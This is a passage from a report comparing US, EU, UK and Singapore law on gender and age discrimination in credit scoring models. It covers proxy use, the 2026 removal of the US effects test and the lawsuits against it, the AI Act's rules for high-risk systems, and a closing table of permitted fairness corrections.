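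The law gives lenders more freedom to use age. A US lender may use it in a statistically sound scoring system as long as the system doesn't count age against applicants aged 62 or over. UK law lets financial firms use age to assess risk if they rely on relevant and reliable information.

A lender doesn't avoid the US ban by using predicted gender instead of recorded gender. NCLC reports that the new official commentary on Regulation B still prohibits neutral criteria that a lender uses as proxies "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of a protected characteristic. The method that worked best in the Home Credit experiments, predicting each applicant's gender to help women, seems to fit that description exactly.

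It is less clear whether the same legal wording covers a lender that compares several hundred models that don't use gender and picks the one with the smallest gap between women and men. The lender intends to help women, but the model it picks treats women and men who submit identical forms the same way.

US law has one remedy for thin credit files that requires no gender data. A lender that uses credit history must consider accounts that both spouses may use or must repay. If the applicant asks, it must also consider accounts in a spouse's name that accurately reflect the applicant's creditworthiness. A wife whose name never went on the mortgage could ask the lender to consider that account. This helps only if she knows about the rule and can show how she contributed to the payments.

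The EU's main law on this subject, Directive 2004/113, requires equal treatment of women and men in access to goods and services. It originally let countries exempt insurers that had accurate statistics showing sex affected risk. Test-Achats, a Belgian consumer group, challenged the exemption, and in March 2011 the Court of Justice struck it down, with effect from 21 December 2012. The Court reasoned that the directive treats women and men as comparable for insurance purposes, so an exemption with no time limit would defeat the directive's aim. The ruling did not depend on whether sex predicts risk.

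That case concerned insurance premiums, but loans fall under the directive's general ban on direct discrimination, which has no exception for accurate statistics. The Finnish tribunal likewise rejected a statistical defence. Banks in the EU therefore can't use gender to approve more customers at the same overall risk, as TymeBank could have done.

The UK's Equality Act has the same effect, and the UK kept its ban on gender-based insurance prices after leaving the EU. The Act also allows proportionate "positive action" to overcome a disadvantage. A bank might argue that this lets it accept women at a higher estimated risk than men. That argument would be risky, because a man with the same estimated risk as an accepted woman could point to her better treatment.

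Singapore has no general law against sex discrimination in lending. In 2018 its financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, published non-binding principles under which firms should be able to justify using personal attributes as inputs. A firm would have a good case under them for using sex as an input if this reduced its model's errors for women.

### The US dispute over unequal results

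Until July 2026, Regulation B applied an "effects test" to neutral lending rules. If a rule disadvantaged one group, the lender needed a legitimate business reason for it. Even then, the rule could be unlawful if a less unequal alternative would have served the lender equally well.

The bank in the job-tenure example might have failed this test. It approves 40% of women and 67% of men. Job tenure predicts default, so the bank has a business reason for using it. But if the bank also asked why a customer's tenure was short, it could approve 88% of women and 73% of men, and about 4% of its loans would still default. A woman who sued could have pointed to that question as the less unequal alternative.

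The CFPB removed the effects test in a rule it published on 22 April 2026. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a notice to Congress from its auditing agency, confirms that the rule took effect on 21 July. Regulation B now states that ECOA does not provide for the test. The woman would therefore have no claim under the regulation unless the bank had treated women differently or chosen job tenure to disadvantage them.

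The Bureau relies mainly on ECOA's wording. The Supreme Court allowed claims of indirect discrimination under the employment and housing laws because those laws refer to the consequences of an action, in phrases such as "otherwise adversely affect" and "otherwise make unavailable". ECOA only forbids discriminating "on the basis of" sex and other characteristics, which the Bureau reads as referring to treatment rather than results.

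A 2015 Supreme Court decision complicates this reading. The Court held that the Fair Housing Act's section on mortgage lending covers indirect discrimination, although that section doesn't mention effects either. The Bureau replies that the Court barely explained this part of its decision and relied on an older case about a law with effects-based wording nearby. ECOA has no such wording anywhere. The distinction is reasonable, but the need to draw it shows that the missing phrase doesn't settle the matter by itself.

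Opponents of the new rule also cite the text of ECOA, which requires courts to consider whether a violation was intentional when they set punitive damages. This suggests that some violations are unintentional. The Senate report on the 1976 Act supports them more strongly, since it says courts may look at the effects of a lender's practices and names the leading employment case as a guide. Some supporters of the rule dismiss the report because Congress had written the key words two years earlier. This is unconvincing because Congress re-enacted those words in 1976, with the report accompanying the bill.

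The Bureau is also concerned that the effects test pushes lenders to consider sex or race when they design their policies. Opponents reply that the Bureau gave no examples of this. The concern is plausible for a lender that looks only at approval rates, since it may equalise them by treating identical applications differently. But the effects test didn't require equal approval rates, and the job-tenure bank could have satisfied it with a neutral question.

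Better Markets (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, argues that analysing unequal effects is often the only way to detect discrimination by AI models, because it occurs mainly through neutral-looking proxies. Lenders are still allowed to do that analysis, but they now face much less federal pressure to act on what they find. Applicants will rarely be able to prove intent when a training algorithm set the model's weights.

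### Courts, mortgages and state law

The Bureau's reading doesn't bind the courts. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means, which weakens the Bureau's new and old interpretations equally. The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA covers indirect discrimination, and the appeals courts have given no clear answer. Husch Blackwell reports that the Sixth Circuit has assumed that it does, the D.C. Circuit has declined to decide, and the Ninth Circuit has accepted that courts may consider effects. One commenter told the Bureau that the Ninth Circuit had explicitly allowed claims of indirect discrimination.

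Two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in Washington in May 2026, arguing that the rule conflicts with ECOA and that the Bureau did not properly answer objections. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal came from individuals, and a majority opposed it, but the Bureau adopted it unchanged. According to NCLC, the plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule while it considers the case.

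On 29 October the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers filed another challenge (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). The litigation was still ongoing at that point, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

Mortgage lenders must still be able to justify unequal results whatever happens to Regulation B, because the Fair Housing Act covers loans to buy or improve a home and loans secured on one. The US housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its own regulation on indirect discrimination, but it can't repeal the Act or overturn the 2015 Supreme Court ruling that allows indirect discrimination claims under it. A woman with short job tenure may therefore have a federal claim over a refused mortgage but not a refused car loan.

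The rules for car loans, credit cards and personal loans depend largely on the state. According to NCLC, every state except Mississippi has credit discrimination laws, though not all of them clearly cover indirect discrimination. It names California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York as states with strong laws. State enforcement now matters more because the Federal Trade Commission has also stopped pursuing claims of indirect discrimination, as Berry reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026).

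New Jersey adopted a disparate-impact rule in December 2025 that covers home lending and, according to state officials, automated lending decisions. The Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block it on 3 September 2026. According to the summary of its complaint in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026), the association says the rule lets challengers rely on national or census figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants, and doesn't require them to show that a gap is large or statistically significant. The association also says that in home lending, the rule requires the lender to prove that no less discriminatory method was available.

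If this description is accurate, a small lender might have to defend a gap that arose by chance. The association also claims that the safest way to comply is to consider applicants' race. That claim is weaker, because a lender can change a neutral criterion instead. No judge had ruled on the case when Romero wrote.

### Credit programmes and advertising for women

US lenders can't use gender in their ordinary models, but until 21 July 2026 they could set up special purpose credit programmes for women if they had a written plan and showed that women would probably be refused, or offered worse terms, under their usual standards. For-profit lenders can no longer reserve such programmes for people of a particular sex, race, colour or national origin. Programmes run by non-profits or governments are largely unaffected.

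For-profit programmes can still use characteristics such as age or marital status, but NCLC says the lender must show that the characteristic would otherwise have kept each participant from getting credit. It considers this so burdensome that few lenders will try. The Bureau gave a constitutional argument for the restrictions, citing the Supreme Court's ruling against race-conscious admissions at Harvard, according to Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* (2026). In June it also withdrew its earlier advice on setting up these programmes, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Revokes Lending Guidance for Disadvantaged Borrowers* (2026).

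The new rule makes it easier for banks to advertise to women, for example when few women apply. Regulation B bans statements that discourage people from applying because of a protected characteristic, and it now specifies that encouraging one group does not discourage others. NCLC points out that a lender could use the same provision to show its best offers only to groups it prefers.

### Justifying unequal results in Europe and Singapore

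EU lenders have a clearer duty than US lenders. Under the 2004 directive, a neutral rule that puts women at a particular disadvantage is lawful only if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. If a customer presents facts that suggest discrimination, the lender must prove there was none.

After the insurance ruling, the European Commission advised that insurers could still use factors related to gender if these were genuine risk factors in their own right. Its example was engine size, which insurers could use even if men tend to drive more powerful cars. By the same reasoning, a bank could defend using job tenure because tenure predicts default. The bank would find it harder to show that using tenure is *necessary* if asking customers why their tenure is short would predict default better and exclude fewer women. A customer would struggle to make this argument without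 the bank's data.

A newer directive on consumer credit, which EU countries must apply from 20 November 2026, also bars discrimination on grounds that include sex. It gives consumers the right to human review of an automated credit assessment. But a reviewer who looks at only one application can't tell whether the model overestimates women's credit risk in general.

The UK's Equality Act has much the same test for indirect discrimination as the EU directive. The UK's financial regulator also expects firms to monitor whether some groups of customers get worse results than others. Under Singapore's principles, automated decisions should not systematically disadvantage a group without justification, but customers can't sue a lender for ignoring these principles.

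### Rules for automated credit scoring

The AI Act classifies AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Developers must check their training data for bias that could lead to unlawful discrimination, take steps to correct it, keep records and provide for human oversight. Lenders must assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before they first use such a system. These rules cover credit to individuals, not companies, and may not cover logistic regression.

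Under the Act, these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind. Lenders should check the final text of the amendment, because without it the duties would already apply.

The AI Act requires training data to be sufficiently representative of the people the lender will use the model to assess. The job-tenure bank could meet that requirement, since its past customers closely resemble its applicants, and still overestimate the risk of women with short tenure. The Act does not specify which of statistical parity, equal opportunity or calibration a lender should use, and it sets no limit on the size of a gap.

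US guidance is less demanding. On 4 November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners titled with the US government's new term for AI. The framework covers many uses, including credit decisions. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that it lists, among the things a bank may consider, how representative the data are. The framework creates no enforceable requirements, but Schroeder's *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (2026) reports that banks usually follow such guidance closely.

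NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports that Better Markets criticised the framework for ignoring the risk that AI models will reject creditworthy applicants without a clear reason, and for letting banks decide how AI affects fair lending. The second criticism is stronger, because ECOA already requires lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal, and the 2026 rule did not change that. But reasons alone would not expose the problem in the job-tenure example, because the bank could truthfully tell every woman it refused that she had not been in her job long enough. Better Markets also proposed independent audits of lending models, which would be more likely to reveal the problem.

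In April the OCC and the Federal Reserve revised their guidance on managing the risks of statistical models, but excluded generative AI and AI agents as too new, according to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026). A bank that used a language model to assess applications would therefore have less guidance than one that used a conventional scorecard.

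### Which tests and corrections each regime permits

Lenders may compare results by gender everywhere, but they may not use gender to make decisions, except perhaps in Singapore. The law is least settled on corrections that use gender while building a model but then treat identical applications alike, such as reweighing the training data. A lender can argue that nobody is treated differently because of their gender, but a man who is refused a loan can argue that the lender adjusted the model to favour women. Question marks in the table show where the law is unsettled.

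| Practice | United States | European Union | United Kingdom | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record gender | Larger mortgage lenders must; for most other consumer credit, only to test compliance | Yes, for a lawful purpose | Yes, for a lawful purpose | Yes, for a reasonable purpose |
| Compare approvals, errors and defaults by gender | Yes, often with inferred gender | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Use gender as an input, or set separate cut-offs | No | No | No; positive action (?) | Yes, if justified |
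| Use predicted gender as an input | No | Probably not (?) | Probably not (?) | Yes, if justified |
| Reweigh or rebalance training data by gender | ? | ? | ? | Yes, if justified |
| Train with gender, then average it out | ? | ? | ? | Yes, if justified |
| Pick the fairest of several equally accurate blind models | Probably (?) | Probably (?) | Probably (?) | Yes |
| Ask why job tenure is short | Yes, but not about plans to have children | Yes, but maternity must not count against anyone | Yes, but maternity must not count against anyone | Yes |
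| Reserve a loan programme for women | Not for-profit lenders; others may | Only if proportionate (?) | Only if proportionate (?) | Yes, if justified |
| Must justify unequal results from a neutral model | Mortgages: yes. Other credit: in some states; under ECOA (?) | Yes | Yes | Expected, but not binding |
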